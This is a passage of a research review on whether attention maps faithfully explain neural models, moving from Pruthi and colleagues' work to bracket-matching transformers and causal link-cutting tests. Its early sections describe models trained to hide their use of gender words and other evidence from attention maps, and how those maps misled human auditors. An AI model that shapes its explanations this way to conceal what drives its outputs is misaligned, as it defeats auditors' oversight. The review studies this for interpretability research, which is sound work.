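- Decide from a short biography whether someone is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most of the surgeons were men, and the researchers strengthened this link by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. The words to hide were gender words such as "she" and "Mr.".
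- Decide whether a biography is about a woman or a man, where the labels came entirely from the pronouns.
- Judge a film review that has an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia attached. The words to hide were the whole review.
- Predict from a recommendation letter whether a graduate school admitted the applicant. The words to hide were the applicant's rank and percentile.

During training, they added a penalty to the usual objective:

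$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^\top m)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for each word to hide and 0 for the rest, so $\alpha^\top m$ is the total attention on the hidden words, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ if those words have half of the attention, but only 0.01λ if they have 1%. Unlike the adversary that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained in 2019, which was rewarded for any change to the map, a model trained with this penalty can still highlight other words sensibly.

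The table gives percentages for $\lambda = 0.1$. For BERT, it shows the attention in whichever head gave the hidden words the most.

| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, ordinary training | Attention on the words | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, recurrent | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Gender, recurrent | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | below 0.000001 |
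| Film review, recurrent | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
| Film review, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.7 | below 0.01 |
| Letters, recurrent | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 76.9 | 3.9 |

In the occupation task, attention on gender words almost disappeared while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model without those words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model must still have used them. But the gap is only 3.1 points, so gender words determined the answer in few cases. The gender task gives stronger evidence, because accuracy would fall by more than a third without the pronouns.

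The method didn't always work. The recurrent model lost most of its advantage on the film reviews. On the letters, a stronger penalty reduced attention on the rank and percentile to below 0.01%, but accuracy fell to 74.2%, no better than when those two details were left out. Pruthi and colleagues suspected that their smaller models lacked the capacity to classify the reviews and also keep the evidence out of the attention map.

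Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, reran the experiments, except those on the letters, which were private. Their recurrent occupation model placed 3.70% of its attention on gender words, compared with the original 0.08%, and had an accuracy of 96.6%. With the stronger penalty, the share fell to 0.015%. Making the film-review models' word vectors up to four times as long didn't prevent the loss of accuracy, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain it. They suggest that penalising attention to an entire review leaves the model nothing useful to attend to. A biography, by contrast, still contains substitutes for its pronouns, such as the name "Mark".

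Those substitutes probably don't undermine the occupation result. The penalised model could have switched from pronouns to names, but the comparison model without gender words had the same names available and reached only 93.3%.

### Hiding the alignment

Pruthi and colleagues also penalised attention to the correct source word in models that generate a sequence. In three artificial tasks, the model had to copy a sequence of random symbols, reverse it, or swap the symbols in each pair, so the source of every output symbol is certain. For English–German translation, they used the fast-align program to identify the source words, so that reference is less exact. The table leaves out the swapping task, which gave similar results.

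| Attention | Copying: accuracy | On the source | Reversal: accuracy | On the source | Translation: BLEU | On the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 98.8% | 100 | 94.1% | 24.4 | 20.6% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 100 | 27.3% | 100 | 27.6% | 23.7 | 7.0% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 92.9 | 0.02% | 99.8 | 0.01% | 20.6 | 1.1% |
| Uniform | 93.8 | 5.2% | 88.1 | 4.7% | 18.5 | 5.9% |
| None | 84.1 | – | 84.1 | – | 14.9 | – |

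A model can therefore reverse a sequence almost perfectly while its map puts practically no weight on the correct symbols. One or two bad training runs probably explain the lower figure for copying, since accuracy varied widely across the five runs and averaged 99.9% when Habacker and colleagues repeated them.

The bottom row shows that these models could get most symbols right without attention, using only the encoder's final state. So the task determines which symbol the model needs, but not how information about that symbol reaches the output. Translation depended more on attention, and hiding the alignment lowered BLEU by 3.8 points under the stronger penalty. Even then, the system translated better than one with uniform attention.

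### How the information got through

The recurrent models had already copied the evidence to other positions by mixing information between words. After training the gender classifier with the penalty, Pruthi and colleagues set its attention on every pronoun to exactly zero, and it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. A simpler model without this mixing fell to about 50% in the same test.

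In that simpler model, the vectors for the pronouns instead grew much longer during training, which made up for their small weights. A map that multiplied each weight by the length of its vector would reveal this, but not the copying in the recurrent model.

For BERT, the researchers blocked attention between the hidden words and the others in every layer, but left both groups linked to the marker at the start of the text, whose final state gives the answer. According to Habacker and colleagues, the penalty covered only the last of the 12 layers. The marker could therefore have collected the evidence in earlier layers, so someone who inspected all the layers might have noticed.

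The sequence models learned different solutions depending on their random starting point. Some attended one or two positions away from the correct symbol, where the neighbouring state contained the information required. Others put all their attention on the first hidden state. A few of these outperformed models trained without attention even after the researchers switched their attention off, which suggests that attention had helped during training although the trained models didn't depend on it.

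### What people concluded from the maps

To test whether the maps would fool people, Pruthi and colleagues showed them to three graduate students who didn't know about the research. Each student saw 50 biographies with the recurrent model's predicted occupation and highlights from ordinary attention, another 50 with highlights from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, and 50 with highlights from the penalised model. For each biography, the students said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. After each set, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions.

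| Source of the highlights | "Influenced by gender" | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| 2019 adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalised attention | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. The 2019 adversary's maps usually highlighted a single uninformative word, and the students didn't believe them. The penalised model's maps looked reasonable because they still highlighted words like "medicine".

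Three people are too few to estimate how often such maps would mislead an auditor, and Habacker and colleagues didn't repeat the study for that reason. Each student gave only one trust rating per set, so the difference between 3.00 and 2.67 is one point from one student. The answers about gender are more convincing, because the students agreed almost perfectly and never suspected gender when the map hid it. They probably looked for highlighted gender words, as many readers of such a map would.

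The maps misled people because someone had trained the model to produce misleading ones. An organisation under investigation could do the same, so an auditor shouldn't accept an attention map as proof that a model ignores gender. But the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading maps.

### What ordinary training does

The unpenalised models in the same study are evidence for attention maps. In the occupation task, gender words made up 6.5% of the biographies but received 50.3% of the recurrent model's attention. In the copying task, the correct symbol received 98.8% of the attention.

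Snell, Zhong and colleagues offer an explanation (*Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, 2021). Early in training, the weights are nearly uniform, and the model learns which input words often occur with which outputs. Once it has learned that "house" goes with "maison", putting more weight on "house" reduces its errors, so attention moves there. To support this, they built a copying task in which the links between individual words are hard to learn, and found that attention failed to develop and the model couldn't learn to copy.

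Ordinary training can also produce a poor map. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent classifier reached over 97% accuracy, which is possible only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, their average share of the attention was 10.3%.

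In a second version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label, and those in the second half were random. The first model trained put almost all its attention on the informative articles and, shown alone, would have been a convincing example. Ten more runs didn't reproduce the pattern. On average, the informative articles received 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. When the informative articles were in the second half instead, they received 12.0%, and the random ones received about as much.

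Context mixing can explain why these maps failed, but it does not always draw attention away from the evidence. The recurrent gender classifier also mixed information between positions, and it still put 96.8% of its attention on pronouns. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a map before using it on a real problem, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that the map highlights that feature. Their results suggest repeating the test with several random starting points.

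### Matching brackets

Bracket matching is a cleaner test of transformers. The model reads a string such as "([" and predicts what can come next. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. We therefore know which earlier bracket determines the type of each closing bracket.

Someone inspecting such a model would expect its map to highlight that open bracket. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, reported readable maps that fit this way of solving the task. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) showed how two layers could solve it this way. The first layer averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, which gives the nesting depth divided by the number of brackets so far. The second layer uses the depth to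 find the matching bracket.

But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a two-layer transformer can also solve the task with uniform attention. The trick is to make matched brackets cancel. Suppose "(" adds a vector $a$ to the average and its partner ")" adds $-a$, while "[" adds $b$ and "]" adds $-b$. After "([]", uniform attention gives

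$$\frac{a + b - b}{3} = \frac{a}{3}$$

Only "(" is left, and later parts of the model can compute that ")" is the correct closing bracket. If several brackets are still open, their vectors can also encode depth, which lets the model identify the innermost one. The map would colour all the brackets equally, although only one determines the answer.

Wen and colleagues then trained two-layer models with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. All the models were at least 97% accurate, but most of the maps did not show the expected pattern. To measure how much the maps varied, they added up the squared differences between the attention weights of models trained from 40 random starting points. On one test string, the average was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the model received information about position, compared with 2.85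 for random maps. It fell to 0.24 when the first layer could pass on only each bracket's type and depth. The attention pattern therefore depends heavily on what the earlier layer encodes.

A readable map can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to output the same brackets it received. Its attention seemed to pick out closing brackets, which wouldn't help it copy opening ones. The model could copy each bracket through the residual connection, which bypasses attention. Wen and colleagues call the example representative but don't report how often such maps occur.

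### Cutting a single link

Wen and colleagues looked at the attention patterns but didn't test the effect of removing part of one. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran that test in similar two-layer models in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Their models showed the expected pattern. In the harder versions of the task, the second layer at a closing bracket put more than 98% of its attention on the matching open bracket.

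To cut the link to that bracket, they set its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero and shares the attention among the remaining positions. They measured accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart:

- Cutting the link to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points.
- Cutting a random link lowered it by 1.4 points.

The random link is an easy comparison because it usually has almost no weight to lose. But a drop of nearly 97 points makes it unlikely that the model relied much on another route. In a second experiment that supports this, Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model got its partner wrong, then restored the original internal state at the closing bracket. Restoring the state after the second attention step always corrected the answer, but this was guaranteed because nothing later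 in the model could reintroduce the error. Restoring it before that step didn't help, which is more informative because it shows that the opening bracket's type had not yet reached that position.

The models' hidden states also encoded nesting depth and the distance between brackets. A probe's depth estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. Removing the directions that encoded depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions. Removing the two directions that best encoded distance also had no effect, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 19.7 points.

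The models do use this information at least some of the time. When Sharma and colleagues removed the matching components from the query and key vectors, attention on the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. The first removal seems to have come too late, after the second layer had found the bracket. Removing 16 distance directions from the hidden states also caused a drop of 31.6 points, though removing 16 random directions caused a drop about twice as large.

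### Why the two bracket studies differ

The task was much harder in the 2026 study, with 20 to 40 types of bracket, 10 to 18 levels of nesting and training strings of up to 512 brackets. This may have made the cancelling trick impractical. In the proof, each combination of type and depth has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Two types and four levels need only 8 directions, which fit in a state with 50 entries. Twenty types and ten levels need 200, but the largest states in the 2026 study had 64 entries. A model could fit more directions by letting them overlap. Neither study tests whether the trick became impractical for this reason.

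The studies also measure different things. Wen and colleagues compared many models to see whether training reliably produces the expected pattern, while Sharma and colleagues tested whether the pattern mattered in models that had it. Even among Sharma and colleagues' models, one bracket model did the matching in the first layer instead of the second and was just as accurate. So high accuracy doesn't establish which map to expect, but when a model has a clear map, cutting the highlighted link can show whether the model's answer depends on that link.

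A map can also look odd and still be faithful. With uniform attention and cancelling vectors, the model uses every bracket. The map accurately shows what goes into the average, but it doesn't show that most of the contributions cancel.

### From toy tasks to large models

Sharma and colleagues found similar results for simple English sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject despite up to three distracting nouns. In three of four models, cutting the second layer's link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth had partly used the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they cut the link in both layers. They point out that all these models have two layers and one head, and that a single item determines the answer in all the tasks.

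When one item determines the answer, attention and causal tests can also agree in a model with more heads. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) examined a transformer that can sometimes answer by copying from an earlier fact in its input. One head attended to the answer to be copied. Transferring that head's output into a run where copying was impossible had an average effect of 0.91, while no other head's effect exceeded 0.08.

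Attention maps and tests that replace a model's internal states can disagree when the evidence is spread out. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a model solved a number-theory problem from a long list of values. The positions for the primes 11 and 13 received the most attention. But in the replacement tests, the position for 31 had the largest effect, though its attention weight was below 0.01 in the head that the paper lists. The position for 11 was not among the top ten. The map correctly suggested that primes mattered, but not which ones. Even the largest effect was only 0.034, so no single link could have settled the answer the way one did for brackets.

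Language models can also perform what looks like one operation in several ways. A copied random symbol has one correct source, but a copied word may span several tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that some heads attend to the next token to be copied, while others attend to the word's last token and seem to carry over its meaning. A map can therefore highlight two positions for the same word, and cutting one attention link may not stop the model from copying the word through the other.

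More layers also give information more routes around a blocked attention link. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked attention to the question from the position where a vision-language model produces its answer, in every text layer. The model could still respond to the question because tokens in between had copied its content. The test therefore measured only what the answer position gained from reading the question directly. The researchers also tried cutting off the tokens in between, but the results were less clear. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the effect of blocking attention links depended on the prompt and on which group of five layers the researchers chose, so they did not use these results as their main evidence.
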